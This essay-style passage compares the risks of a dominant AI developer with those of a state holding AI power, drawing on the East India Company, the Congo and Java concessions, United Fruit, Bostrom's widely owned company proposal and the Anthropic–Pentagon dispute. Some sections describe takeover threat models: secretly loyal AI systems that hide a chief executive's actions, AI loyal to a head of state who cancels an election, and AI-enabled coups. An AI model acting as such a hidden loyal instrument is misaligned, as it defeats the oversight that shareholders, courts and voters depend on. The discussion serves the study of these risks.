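The journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, thinks that AI companies abuse their power. In a webinar summarised in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Hidden Forces Driving the AI Boom*, she said that they claim resources that are not theirs, exploit a great deal of labour, monopolise the production of knowledge and present themselves as good empires in a race for survival. Her evidence on labour includes interviews in Kenya with people who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and sexual text for a filter that OpenAI needed for ChatGPT.

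One of the hosts asked whether such work might help poor countries develop. Hao replied that the workers wanted that, with training, stable pay and health care, but rarely got it. Low pay alone does not show that a company leaves people worse off than they would be without it, but spending a day reading such material may leave them worse off. Either way, OpenAI set the terms of a job in Kenya without governing the country, and the charge of exploitation can be judged without the word "empire".

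Hao went further and said one could argue that hardly any government is more powerful than these companies. This is hard to reconcile with her remark in the same webinar that they spend enormous sums without a business model that could recoup the money. A company in that position depends on its investors, while a government can raise taxes and command an army.

Her point about knowledge is more useful for judging a future dominant developer. She argued that the companies have hired most of the leading AI researchers and that this has distorted the science, much as climate research would suffer if oil companies paid most climate scientists. Governments need independent experts to judge whether a developer's systems are dangerous or its demands reasonable. Without such experts, governments may not realise when they have reason to resist a developer.

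### Whether a coalition could form in time

The online essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* (2026) argues that whether an AI hegemon emerges depends on whether a contender can reach "escape velocity" before the coalition against it can stop it. Escape velocity is the level of power beyond which an actor's growth sustains itself.

The essay cites Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan as powers that expanded fast and then lost to coalitions. It emphasizes the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which shows that even bitter ideological enemies can join forces if they have enough time and a threatening enough opponent.

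However, attacks brought those two together, not time. The Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany until Germany invaded it in June 1941, and the United States entered the war after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A developer that attacked nobody and sold useful services would give its opponents no such reason to unite. Coalitions also sometimes lose. Napoleon defeated several before one defeated him, and in ancient China the state of Qin broke up the alliances against it and had conquered its six main rivals by 221 BC. The essay's examples are all failed bids, which makes coalitions look more reliable than they are.

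The essay cites early signs of balancing in the AI industry, mostly against Anthropic: a price war started by Meta, large AI companies' joint support for open-weight models, and Anthropic's disputes with the American government. These events are weak evidence that anyone fears a hegemon, because companies also cut prices and support open models for ordinary commercial reasons. The essay suggests tracking how close an actor is to escape velocity by watching companies' revenue growth and countries' shares of computing power, but revenue would give no warning if a company kept its best systems for itself.

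A single state might be able to act without waiting for a coalition. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any country making an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect rivals to sabotage it, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. The deterrent depends on rivals noticing the bid in time and being willing to act. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

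Sabotage by foreign states would also be a poor remedy if the threat came from a company that had become more powerful than its own government. A reader commenting on the escape-velocity essay objects that it shifts from discussing any actor to discussing countries. If the change came fast and people were still in control, this reader would expect the developer to wield the superintelligence, rather than its home government. That government would then also need to balance against the company.

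## The case that a company would rule worse than a state

Realists expect any dominant power to misuse its position. An older argument holds that it matters whether the ruler is a government or a business, because the two make their money differently. Companies have governed large territories, so there is some evidence to test this argument.

### Why merchants make bad rulers

Adam Smith compared the interests of a sovereign with those of a merchant in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A sovereign lives on taxes, which come out of what the people produce, so he gains when they produce more and get a good price for it. A trading company wants to buy their goods cheaply and sell them at a high price elsewhere, and does best when nobody else can bid for them.

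Smith had the English East India Company in mind. It ruled Bengal and also held a legal monopoly of British trade with Asia. Its interest as a ruler was to welcome rival buyers, because they would have raised the value of Bengal's harvests and with it the land rent that supplied most of its revenue, but its interest as a merchant was to keep them out.

Smith thought the Company was misjudging its own interest, because the revenue was worth more than the monopoly. Suppose a province produces goods worth 500 in an open market and the ruler takes a fifth, or 100. If the ruler shuts out other buyers, production falls to 350 and revenue to 70, so the monopoly is a mistake unless it adds more than 30 to the ruler's trading profit. Smith believed it added little, and that the directors kept it because they still saw government as a sideline to trade. But if it added 50, shutting out other buyers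 would be profitable, and cleverer directors would do it more thoroughly. The people would keep 280 instead of 400 whether or not the ruler gained.

The Company's employees in India had even less reason to care about Bengal. They traded on their own account and hoped to go home rich. The Company's monopoly covered only trade with Europe, but its employees could try to corner anything people bought or sold, including food. Smith had heard of officials who made peasants plough up poppies and sow rice to raise the price of opium the officials already held. He thought it useless to forbid such trade by letter from ten thousand miles away. He blamed the employees' situation rather than their character, and thought their critics would probably have done no better.

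Smith objected to a company both trading and ruling, but this does not mean he wanted the state to rule directly. Donoghue (2024) argues in *Adam Smith on the "Wretched Spirit of Monopoly"* that he wanted to abolish the Company's monopoly and let it keep administering Indian territory under Parliament's supervision. Other scholars think he wanted the Crown to take over.

Smith also criticized governments. He calculated that Britain had spent more than £90 million on a single war over its colonies, largely to protect a monopoly that enriched its merchants and cost everyone else money. He wrote that such a policy suited "a nation whose government is influenced by shopkeepers". A state can rule like a merchant if merchants have enough influence over it. He added that no nation had ever voluntarily given up a province, however unprofitable, because the officials who governed the province would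 lose their posts and chances to get rich.

### Bengal after 1765

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company had helped to defeat his forces the year before. The local ruler, the nawab, remained in charge of civil administration. The Company collected the region's revenue without clear responsibility for its people, and within a few years it had raised land revenue by about 30%.

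The rains were poor in 1768 and failed in 1769, and by May 1770 huge numbers of people were starving. The Company's council in Calcutta paid for part of a scheme to hand out rice, but it fed only about 3,000 people a day in Calcutta and Burdwan. Meanwhile the Company bought rice for its army and, on the advice of its chief Indian administrator, raised taxes by 10% to meet its revenue target. Many of its employees and their Indian agents cornered the local grain trade, as one would expect from Smith's account of their incentives.

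Nobody knows how many people died. The Company's directors estimated that a third of the population had died, and the Environment & Society Portal still gives a figure of up to ten million. The historian Rajat Datta puts the toll at about 1.2 million. The demographer Tim Dyson considers ten million very unlikely but gives no number. Officials had almost no population data outside Calcutta, and they may have counted villagers as dead when they had moved away.

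Historians also disagree about how far to blame the Company. It did not cause the drought, and Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, notes that a smallpox epidemic made matters worse. Roy argues more generally that people who blame Indian famines on politics overestimate what governments of the time could do with so little money and information. Still, even if the Company lacked the means to import food, it could have cut taxes instead of raising them.

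Showing that a company ruled worse than a state requires showing that a state did better in similar conditions. The British Crown took over India from the East India Company in 1858, and its record in the following decades was no better. Roy lists three famines between 1876 and 1900 that each killed more than a million people, and estimates of the deaths in the first range from 5.6 to 9.6 million. Famines then became rare, apart from the Bengal famine of 1943, although British rule lasted until 1947. Roy concludes that colonial rule cannot by itself explain both why famines were so common and why they stopped.

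The economist Amartya Sen blamed the 1943 Bengal famine partly on the indifference of the imperial government, which felt no obligation to the people it ruled. On that view, the Crown's takeover from the Company in 1858 mattered less than it seemed to, because Indians could not dismiss either one.

### How long Parliament took

Parliament did eventually take control, in stages.

| Year | Years after the revenue grant | Act | Main change |
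|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 8 | Regulating Act | A governor-general and council for Bengal, and a Supreme Court in Calcutta |
| 1784 | 19 | India Act | A government board in London supervised the Company's rule |
| 1813 | 48 | Charter Act | Ended the monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | 68 | Charter Act | Ended the Company's trading but left it governing India |
| 1858 | 93 | Government of India Act | Transferred India to the Crown after the rebellion of 1857 |

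Ministers could overrule the Company on political questions from 1784, so ninety-three years overstates the delay. But the early laws were weak. The Act of 1773 didn't touch the trading monopoly and left the Company's officials in London with much control over events in India. Smith complained that the Act had not ended the disorder in India.

Parliament was supposed to restrain the Company, but 13 of the Company's 24 directors sat in Parliament between 1768 and 1774, as Donoghue reports, and many other politicians held Company shares. From 1767 the government took £400,000 a year from the Company, so it shared in the proceeds of the taxes it might have questioned. Parliament acted in 1773 only after the Company had run out of money and asked for a loan.

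A dominant AI developer might never need a loan, and politicians could have similar reasons to overlook its conduct if its taxes paid for public services or their voters' pensions were invested in its shares. Even the first eight years would be a long wait, since OpenAI went from releasing its first GPT model in 2018 to selling GPT-6 by 2026.

### What other company-states did

The political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman traced the wider history of company-states in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), meaning chartered companies that also governed territory, raised taxes and waged war. European rulers licensed them from about 1600 because they wanted trade and influence overseas but could not afford the ships and forts themselves. The English and Dutch East India companies were the most successful. Governments revived the idea in the late nineteenth century, mainly in Africa, where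 most of the new companies struggled to make money.

The worst of them fit Smith's argument closely. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 people of the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, and brought in enslaved people to work the plantations. Smith repeated reports that the Dutch burned spices in good years and paid people to strip clove and nutmeg trees on islands they did not occupy, to keep the price up. A ruler who lived by taxing the islands would have had no reason to destroy their crops.

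The Hudson's Bay Company behaved differently from the Dutch company. Its 1670 charter gave it a vast part of what is now Canada, but for most of the next two centuries it made its money by buying furs from Indigenous hunters. It needed them alive, skilled and willing to trade, and it fought few wars against them. Its shareholders wanted profits as much as the Dutch shareholders did, but it had no substitute for its hunters, while the Dutch company could replace the people of Banda with slaves.

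A company could rule harshly even when it made little profit. The British South Africa Company governed what is now Zimbabwe from the 1890s until 1923 without paying its shareholders a dividend. It took much of the best land from the Ndebele and Shona, and taxed Africans in ways that pushed them to work for settlers.

### Rubber in the Congo and sugar in Java

Stories about individual companies cannot separate the effects of company rule from those of everything else that happened in a place. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) comes closer to doing so in a study of the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned personally from 1885 to 1908.

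In 1892 Leopold gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, sole rights to collect wild rubber in parts of the north. Their European agents earned more for delivering more rubber. The companies had armed militias and the help of the colony's army, and they made village chiefs enforce rubber quotas. Chiefs who refused were killed, and the companies replaced them with outsiders. By one estimate, ten million people, about half the population, died across the whole Congo between 1880 and 1920.

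Leopold's officials knew little about the interior, so they drew the boundaries of the concessions along river basins. Land and people just inside a boundary were much like those just outside it, so if villages on the two sides differ today, the concession is a likely cause. Lowes and Montero used household surveys from 2007 and 2014 and found that people inside the old concessions had less education, less wealth and worse health, about a century after the companies had left. They looked for signs that migration or later missionary work explained the gap and found none.

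To find out why the damage lasted, they questioned 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of the Anversoise concession, about the villages their families had come from. Chiefs in villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. These chiefs also did less to maintain roads and schools or to settle disputes. People whose families came from inside the concessions were more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on one another when they could not rely on a chief.

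These results show that the concessions did lasting harm, but not that a state would have done less. The study compares places inside the concessions with nearby places outside them, and Leopold owned them all. His army backed the companies, and his officials used similar brutality to extract rubber from a separate royal domain. The Belgian state took over in 1908 and announced a clean break, but *After Red Rubber*, a study of one forest district from 1908 to 1914, found that military repression and violence by concession companies continued.

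In Java, by contrast, the colonial state organised the extraction. Under the Cultivation System, which began in 1830, the Dutch government forced villages to grow sugar cane and contracted with factories to process it. Dell and Olken (2017), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared villages on either side of the boundary of each factory's supply area. Villages forced to grow cane had more schools and better-educated people in colonial times, and still do today. Places near the old factories are also richer and more industrialised than similar places where the Dutch could have built factories but did not.

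State extraction left Java better off and company extraction left the Congo worse off, but this may reflect the difference between sugar and wild rubber rather than who was in charge. Sugar factories needed roads, machinery and a trained workforce, all of which remained useful after the colonisers left, while rubber collection needed only labour and a river. Lowes and Montero say this lack of investment sets their Congo case apart, and research on the United Fruit Company in Central America suggests that private firms could also leave useful things behind when they invested. The lasting benefits in Java also don't mean that the growers were treated well. Famine struck parts of central Java in the late 1840s, while the state system was running.

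The two studies therefore give little support to the view that companies are worse colonisers than states. They suggest that it matters what a ruler has to build to get what it wants. An AI developer would resemble the sugar planters in that its data centres need power stations and cables that others could use. It would also resemble the rubber companies, because a data centre employs few people and its owner gains little from educating the rest of the population.

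### What a contract cannot cover

Most governments would first deal with a dominant developer as a supplier. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains when it is risky to hand a public service to a private owner. In their model, a contract covers the basic service but cannot specify every aspect of quality. Whoever runs the service can work on cutting costs, which harms quality somewhat, or on improving quality. A private owner can make any change the contract does not forbid, without the government approval that a public manager would need.

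Prisons were their main example. Suppose the person running a prison could save 10 a year by hiring cheaper, less experienced guards. Working out how to do so takes effort worth 4, and the prison becomes more violent, a harm worth 8. Society loses 2, because 10 − 8 − 4 = −2. A private owner goes ahead because he keeps the 10 and doesn't bear the harm, so he gains 6 after his effort. A public manager has to persuade the government, which subtracts the harm of 8 from the saving of 10. It won't pay him 4 for a gain of 2, so he doesn't make the effort.

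The public manager also has little reason to look for improvements. Suppose a better training scheme for prisoners would be worth 12 to society and again takes effort worth 4. The private owner can hold the idea back until the government pays for it. If they split the benefit evenly, he gets 6, which is more than his effort is worth. The government can replace a public manager and keep much of his idea, so he might get only 3, in which case he does nothing and society misses a net gain of 8.

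With both opportunities available, the private prison is better by 6. If the training scheme were worth only 6, the owner's half would no longer cover his effort. He would still cut costs but would not start the scheme, and the public prison would be better by 2. So private ownership is most dangerous where hidden cost-cutting does a lot of damage and new ideas have little to offer. The three economists thought this a serious argument against private prisons, because a contract can hardly specify in advance when a guard may use force.

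AI fits the model awkwardly. If a government hires a developer to run its benefits office, the contract can set a maximum waiting time and a permitted error rate. It is much harder to specify how carefully the system should treat an unusual case, or that it must give ministers honest advice when the advice would lose the developer money. The developer could also save money by skipping safety tests that no outsider would miss. But AI is improving quickly, and a public agency that built its own system might fall far behind. The model could therefore support using a private supplier today, especially because a government unhappy with one developer can move to another.

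A dominant developer would remove that safeguard, since no other supplier would be good enough. It would also violate the model's assumption that the government can enforce its contract. If the developer could ignore the courts, even the promises written into the contract would depend on its goodwill.

### Who could remove the people in charge

Company directors answer to shareholders, most of whom want a return on their money. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also weigh profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. But under the law of Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do so, not users or foreign governments. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders could not remove him even if they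 agreed to.

The best reason to prefer a democratic government to a company as a holder of great power is that the government has to face its voters. This advantage doesn't extend to people in other countries. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and nobody else could vote out a government that ran an American AI project. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, where he had to work with an elected parliament, but he ruled the Congo as an absolute monarch. A foreign government with a dominant AI might be no more accountable to a Kenyan or a Brazilian than a foreign company would be.

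Shareholders might not control a dominant company either. Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines a chief executive who uses secretly loyal AI systems to take power, while elected institutions remain in place but no longer make important decisions. The resulting society might be peaceful and technologically advanced, but one person would hold power that nobody could take back. Kastner recommends that several independent parties oversee the leading developers, and that companies disclose how they intend their models to behave.

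The scenario illustrates a danger without showing how likely it is. It resembles the problem Smith complained of at the East India Company, whose employees grew rich while the Company ran out of money. The directors couldn't stop their employees from defying them because the employees were on the other side of the world. Similarly, a chief executive could defy shareholders if the AI systems doing the company's work obeyed him and hid his actions from everyone else.

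The head of a government could try the same thing. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a head of state might push for government and military AI to be loyal to him personally instead of to the law, and could then cancel an election.

Cotra argues that private companies should not have the power of nation states. One of her readers replies that governments are more likely to take over the leading AI companies, wholly or in part, before any company becomes that powerful. The reader expects that in the United States, the executive branch would then have great influence over what the most advanced systems are trained to do. That would put those systems under an elected president, but it would also give them to a government that already has an army and a police force.

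## The case that a company is easier to restrain than a state

Some writers would rather leave great power in AI with a company than add it to the force a government already has, because the government would still be stronger and could step in if the company misused that power.

### What a company lacks

A government can send the police to arrest a company's directors or switch off its servers, while a company that wants to stop a government has to persuade a judge or the voters. Forethought suggests this difference might not last, because the first project to build superintelligence might be able to raise its own army very quickly. But it would need factories to equip that army, and its government might notice them in time.

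A company also has no territory. Its data centres need land and electricity, so the state where they stand can inspect them or shut them down. Spreading them over many countries or putting them in space would make this harder. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to deploy up to a million satellites for a planned orbital computing system, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026). American law would still apply to the satellites, and the government could close the launch sites and ground stations, but it could not send inspectors to the satellites themselves.

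Finally, a company can't make its own conduct legal. It needs voters or legislators to pass the laws it wants, though it can spend heavily to influence them. *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Californians rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires in November 2026 after opponents spent $378 million to defeat it. Voters might have rejected the tax without that spending, but a dominant developer could afford to spend as much on every law that affected it.

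### Who can stop a company

A court can order a company to stop what it is doing, fine it until it obeys and jail executives who refuse. People harmed abroad can in principle sue an American developer in an American court, while governments have broad immunity from lawsuits. But courts are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for illegally protecting its monopoly in internet search. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025. In an intelligence explosion, a developer could become dominant long before a case like this reached trial.

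Regulators can act before anyone is harmed, by demanding tests or refusing a licence, but only if the law lets them. The accord that the heads of several AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 gives regulators no such power. Görgen points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a breach.

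Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger measure at the end of November. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that his plan would let the government block a dangerous model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its sale. A power to block sales alone would do little against a developer that built its lead with systems it never sold. The Democrats, who will control Congress from 2027, also say AI demands action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

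Creditors and investors can restrain a developer that spends more than it earns by refusing to provide more money, and a lender can demand early repayment if the company breaks the terms of a loan. This check disappears once the company can fund itself. It also protects creditors rather than customers, since creditors will object to a reckless gamble that endangers their repayment but not to a price rise that ruins the developer's customers.

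A dominant AI developer's customers can leave if another supplier is good enough, but leaving becomes harder as they build more of their work around the developer's systems. Governments are customers too. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* describes a report warning that Western states increasingly depend on private AI firms for their security. A government that depends on a firm in this way may hesitate to punish it.

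Employees can refuse an order, tell the public about it or move to a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had more power than the directors, but they used it to restore a man the board no longer trusted, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale. This check will weaken further if AI systems replace the people who might refuse.

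### What United Fruit did for workers who could leave

The case of the United Fruit Company, an American banana company, is some evidence of how much the option to leave is worth. The company held a large land concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, by Méndez and Van Patten, uses census data from 1973 to 2011 to compare places on either side of the concession's boundary. (A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer, here a buyer of labour.) The study of the Congo rubber concessions used the same method.

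People inside the concessions ended up poorer in the Congo but better off in Costa Rica, where the benefit lasted after the company had gone. Company documents suggest that managers in Costa Rica invested in schools and health care because they worried about attracting and keeping enough workers. Méndez and Van Patten also found that the company invested more where workers could move away more easily.

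Suppose a banana worker could earn 10 a week on a coffee farm, but moving there would cost the equivalent of 6 a week. United Fruit can keep the worker by offering anything worth more than 4. If a new railway cuts the cost of moving to 1, the company has to offer more than 9, though not all of it has to be wages. If a clinic costs the company 1 per worker and is worth 3 to each of them, building it is cheaper than raising pay by 3.

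In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Méndez and Van Patten add that a large foreign firm's effects can be negative where workers are less mobile. This fits the Congo, where villagers had no other employer to turn to. So the difference between the two cases may depend more on what people could do if the company treated them badly than on the companies' character.

A dominant AI developer would employ few people, so most of the world could not pressure it by threatening to quit. But its customers could be in a similar position to the banana workers. If anyone can run a free model that is somewhat worse than the developer's, the developer has to offer terms that leave its customers better off than the free model would. This protection weakens as the developer's model gets further ahead.

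### Bostrom's case for a widely owned company

Nick Bostrom would rather strengthen the ordinary checks on companies than put AI under a single state. His proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Under the model in his paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. Even governments that compete with the host country could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country.

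The host government, most likely the United States, could still ban a product or halt development until the company met safety standards. In return it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

Bostrom prefers a widely owned company to a state project for practical reasons. Property law is old and well tested, while a new international body would have to invent its rules under great pressure. Wide ownership would give influential people in many countries a personal interest in leaving the company alone, and rivals who owned part of it would have less reason to sabotage it. The model is also close to what already exists, so it could begin at once.

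He also argues that it would make an extreme concentration of power less likely. The government could forbid what the company wanted to do, and the company could refuse what the government asked for. A state project would unite the two, probably in secret. In Congress, only a few leaders knew that the Manhattan Project was building an atomic bomb, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

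Bostrom's argument from fairness favours the company over the state. He compares them by Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of people share something equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of humanity, so an American project in which each of them had an equal stake would have a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership around the world is lower, between 0.90 and 0.92.

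A score of 0.91 would result if 9% of humanity shared everything equally, so the company does better, though not by much. But the comparison uses financial stakes to gauge influence, and shareholders need votes to restrain a company. Bostrom gives an example in which one class of shares carries one vote each and another, which could go to the founders, carries a thousand. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all in the second class, and everyone else held the other 99% in the first, the founders would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the others, or 91% of the total. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, and he would like votes to be widely spread as well.

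Measures that protect the company from its government also make the company harder to restrain. Bostrom suggests putting data centres in several countries so that no state could seize them all. He also hopes that politicians who own shares will oppose a government takeover. They might oppose a necessary safety rule for the same reason, much as members of Parliament with East India Company shares were slow to restrain that company.

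Bostrom suggests that a group of countries could each hold a digital key, and the company's American data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending a signal. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, any six could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs. He intends this as a defence against an American seizure, but the countries could also use it to stop the company, provided that its engineers could not bypass it.

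Bostrom accepts that laws would be too slow in an intelligence explosion. Much would then depend on the judgement of the people in charge, and he suggests that government representatives might have to work inside the company. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. With a single company, the government could help it gain a big lead by obstructing its competitors and letting it buy them. This could give the company time for safety work, but it would deliberately create a dominant developer and remove the alternatives that protect its customers and staff.

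The proposal also depends on a state that keeps its promises to investors. The American constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it, but the government also has emergency powers to freeze foreign assets. China's government has much tighter control over its companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* offers a rival proposal, which starts from the risk that the leading country slides into dictatorship. It favours an international project, modelled on Intelsat, with a monopoly on AGI. Bostrom doubts that the United States and China would give up their own efforts for such a project.

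He intends his model for the period before full superintelligence and expects that governance may need fundamental change after that. The model might therefore help prevent a company from becoming dominant, but it provides little guidance on how to restrain one that already is.

### Whether a company or a head of government is likelier to take control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

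Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the head of a democratic government allies with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government.

These rough numbers mix gut estimates with the results of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. There is no record of past cases to test them against. They are best read as one informed person's ranking of the dangers.

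Even at face value, 8% is about a third of the total, which is a lot for the actor that is supposed to be easier to restrain. The estimate also concerns who is likely to gain control, not how they would behave afterwards. The company's share is low because nonplus expects governments to stop most companies before they become dominant, which is no reassurance about a company that already is.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US government

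In 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and the US government each tried to limit what the other could do. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* recounts that the Pentagon blacklisted the company and President Trump called its bosses "leftwing nut jobs".

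The blacklisting did not cripple Anthropic. In November it had what Mint describes as the largest stock-market debut in history. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that the company won its disputes with the government largely because its technology was indispensable. If so, the company became hard for the world's most powerful state to punish well before it was dominant.

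But other explanations are possible. Anthropic sells to businesses all over the world, so it could afford to lose the Pentagon's custom, unlike a traditional arms manufacturer whose main buyer is the American government. The government also had stronger measures available. Bostrom notes that the Defense Production Act lets it compel companies to accept its orders and give them priority. Surviving a blacklisting therefore does not show that a company could survive everything its government might do.

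The dispute gives some support to the idea of a double veto, since a company tried to limit how a state could use AI against people. However, this veto is weak while several companies sell similar models, because the Pentagon can go to another supplier. If only one company had such a model, its refusal would constrain the government far more, but the government would also have less power over the company.

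It is also debatable whether a company should have this veto, since nobody elected Amodei to decide how the American military may use AI. He told CBS in September that he feared a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, and suggested joint oversight by several democratic governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes the interview, objects that AI companies consult the public only on how to adjust their systems, and decide for themselves whether to use the answers. Even people who welcomed Anthropic's stand on surveillance would have no say if the company reversed it.

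Anthropic's new shareholders might want it to soften its approach to the White House, and Mint suggests that its duty to them may force it to. Anthropic's shares fell on the news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is on good terms with Trump, had got his job back. Mint concedes that investors may just have preferred chip makers to AI developers that day.

### When company and state join forces

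All these arguments assume that the company and the government want different things. If they work together, the company could provide AI systems to replace reluctant officials and soldiers, and the government could provide an army and shield the company from courts and competitors. A head of government who wanted AI systems loyal only to himself might get them more easily with a developer's help.

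Two vetoes protect people only to the extent that their holders decide independently. Suppose a president and a chief executive each have a 20% chance of going along with a particular abuse. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that both agree is only 4%. But if the president gives the contract to whichever company is most willing to help, that chance rises towards 20%.

The company and the state could also merge for respectable reasons. In the invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, the American government starts an AI council because it fears that China will overtake it. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security and data analysis. When the president later proposes blocking that company's merger with a competitor, the council uses economic models to predict a collapse, and the proposal fails. The government meant to control the company but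 came to depend on it for the information that control required.

A company without an army can still benefit from a state's use of force. United Fruit built schools for mobile workers in Costa Rica, but it gained from force elsewhere. In 1928 Colombian troops shot striking workers from its plantations. In the early 1950s Guatemala's government took some of the company's unused land for peasants, and the company lobbied Washington against it. The CIA organised the coup that overthrew the Guatemalan president in 1954. Historians disagree about whether the lobbying or fear of communism mattered more, but the company benefited from the coup.

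American politics in late 2026 offers milder examples of closeness between companies and the state. Mint reports that Trump personally invited Huang back to Nvidia and that Huang had deterred the president from regulating AI. Such friendly relations are much less serious than a joint seizure of power. Congress could also still question Huang. According to IBTimes UK, he gave a closed-door interview to two House committees on 1 December, and both a Republican and a Democrat criticised him or his company afterwards.

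*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends giving several actors the means to prevent an AI-enabled coup, so that no two actors could carry one out together. Courts, legislators and rival developers might then need access to advanced AI of their own. In the United States, a law to guarantee this would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. A president allied with the leading company could therefore block it with the support of just over a third of either house.

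## The case that secure power would improve its holder

If one person gained control of superintelligence, whether through a company or a government, everyone else would depend on that person's character and on how power changed it. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2026 that Acton was right about past rulers but wrong about the cause. He thinks the fight for power corrupts people, and that a ruler who no longer had to fight would probably become a better person.

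### Why a safe ruler might be a kinder one

Herd thinks rulers have usually hurt people because they were afraid, greedy or misinformed, and seldom for pleasure. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured and killed, so he had reason to crush anyone who looked like a rival. Russian nobles kept their serfs because freeing them would have made the nobles poor, and some of the worst abuse came from nobles facing ruin. In the late 1950s the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. Herd believes that under dictators, famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, though the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a dictator foresaw and accepted.

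A loyal superintelligence would remove its owner's fear, greed and ignorance. Nobody could overthrow him, he would have more wealth than he could use, and he could get a true answer to any question. Even a little goodwill from him could then greatly benefit everyone else. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a ruler who gave away 1% of it today could pay each of the world's 8.2 billion people about $150 a year. If superintelligence raised output a thousandfold, the same 1% would come to about $150,000 each.

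Herd also expects the ruler's character to improve, because people behave better when they are safe, and their behaviour gradually changes their character. The ruler would have decades or centuries to reflect. He would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and since they could not harm him, he could calmly ask his superintelligence whether they had a point. He might begin by making everyone celebrate a holiday in his honour, but Herd doubts that such whims would last.

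Herd gives a 90 to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person gains control and keeps it for as long as he wants. By "good" he means a future that the people living in it would approve of on the whole, as would many of the most thoughtful people alive now. He puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10%, mainly because the ruler might be a sadist who would remain one however safe he was. Herd gives almost no probability to a mediocre future, which he thinks is unlikely to last. He says that he is very uncertain, that some of his reasoning is weak, and that he found hardly any earlier analysis of the question.

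He fears a single ruler less than a world in which many people each own a superintelligence that obeys them. Any of them could use it to invent weapons, and one weapon with no defence against it might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He would rather nobody built such systems until people understood them better.

### Cousin_it's reply

Herd worked out his case in a written debate with a writer who goes by cousin_it. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each strengthening his statement in response to the other's. Cousin_it also opposes building superintelligence that obeys one person, but if it is going to be built, he would rather many people had it, because he expects defences to improve along with weapons.

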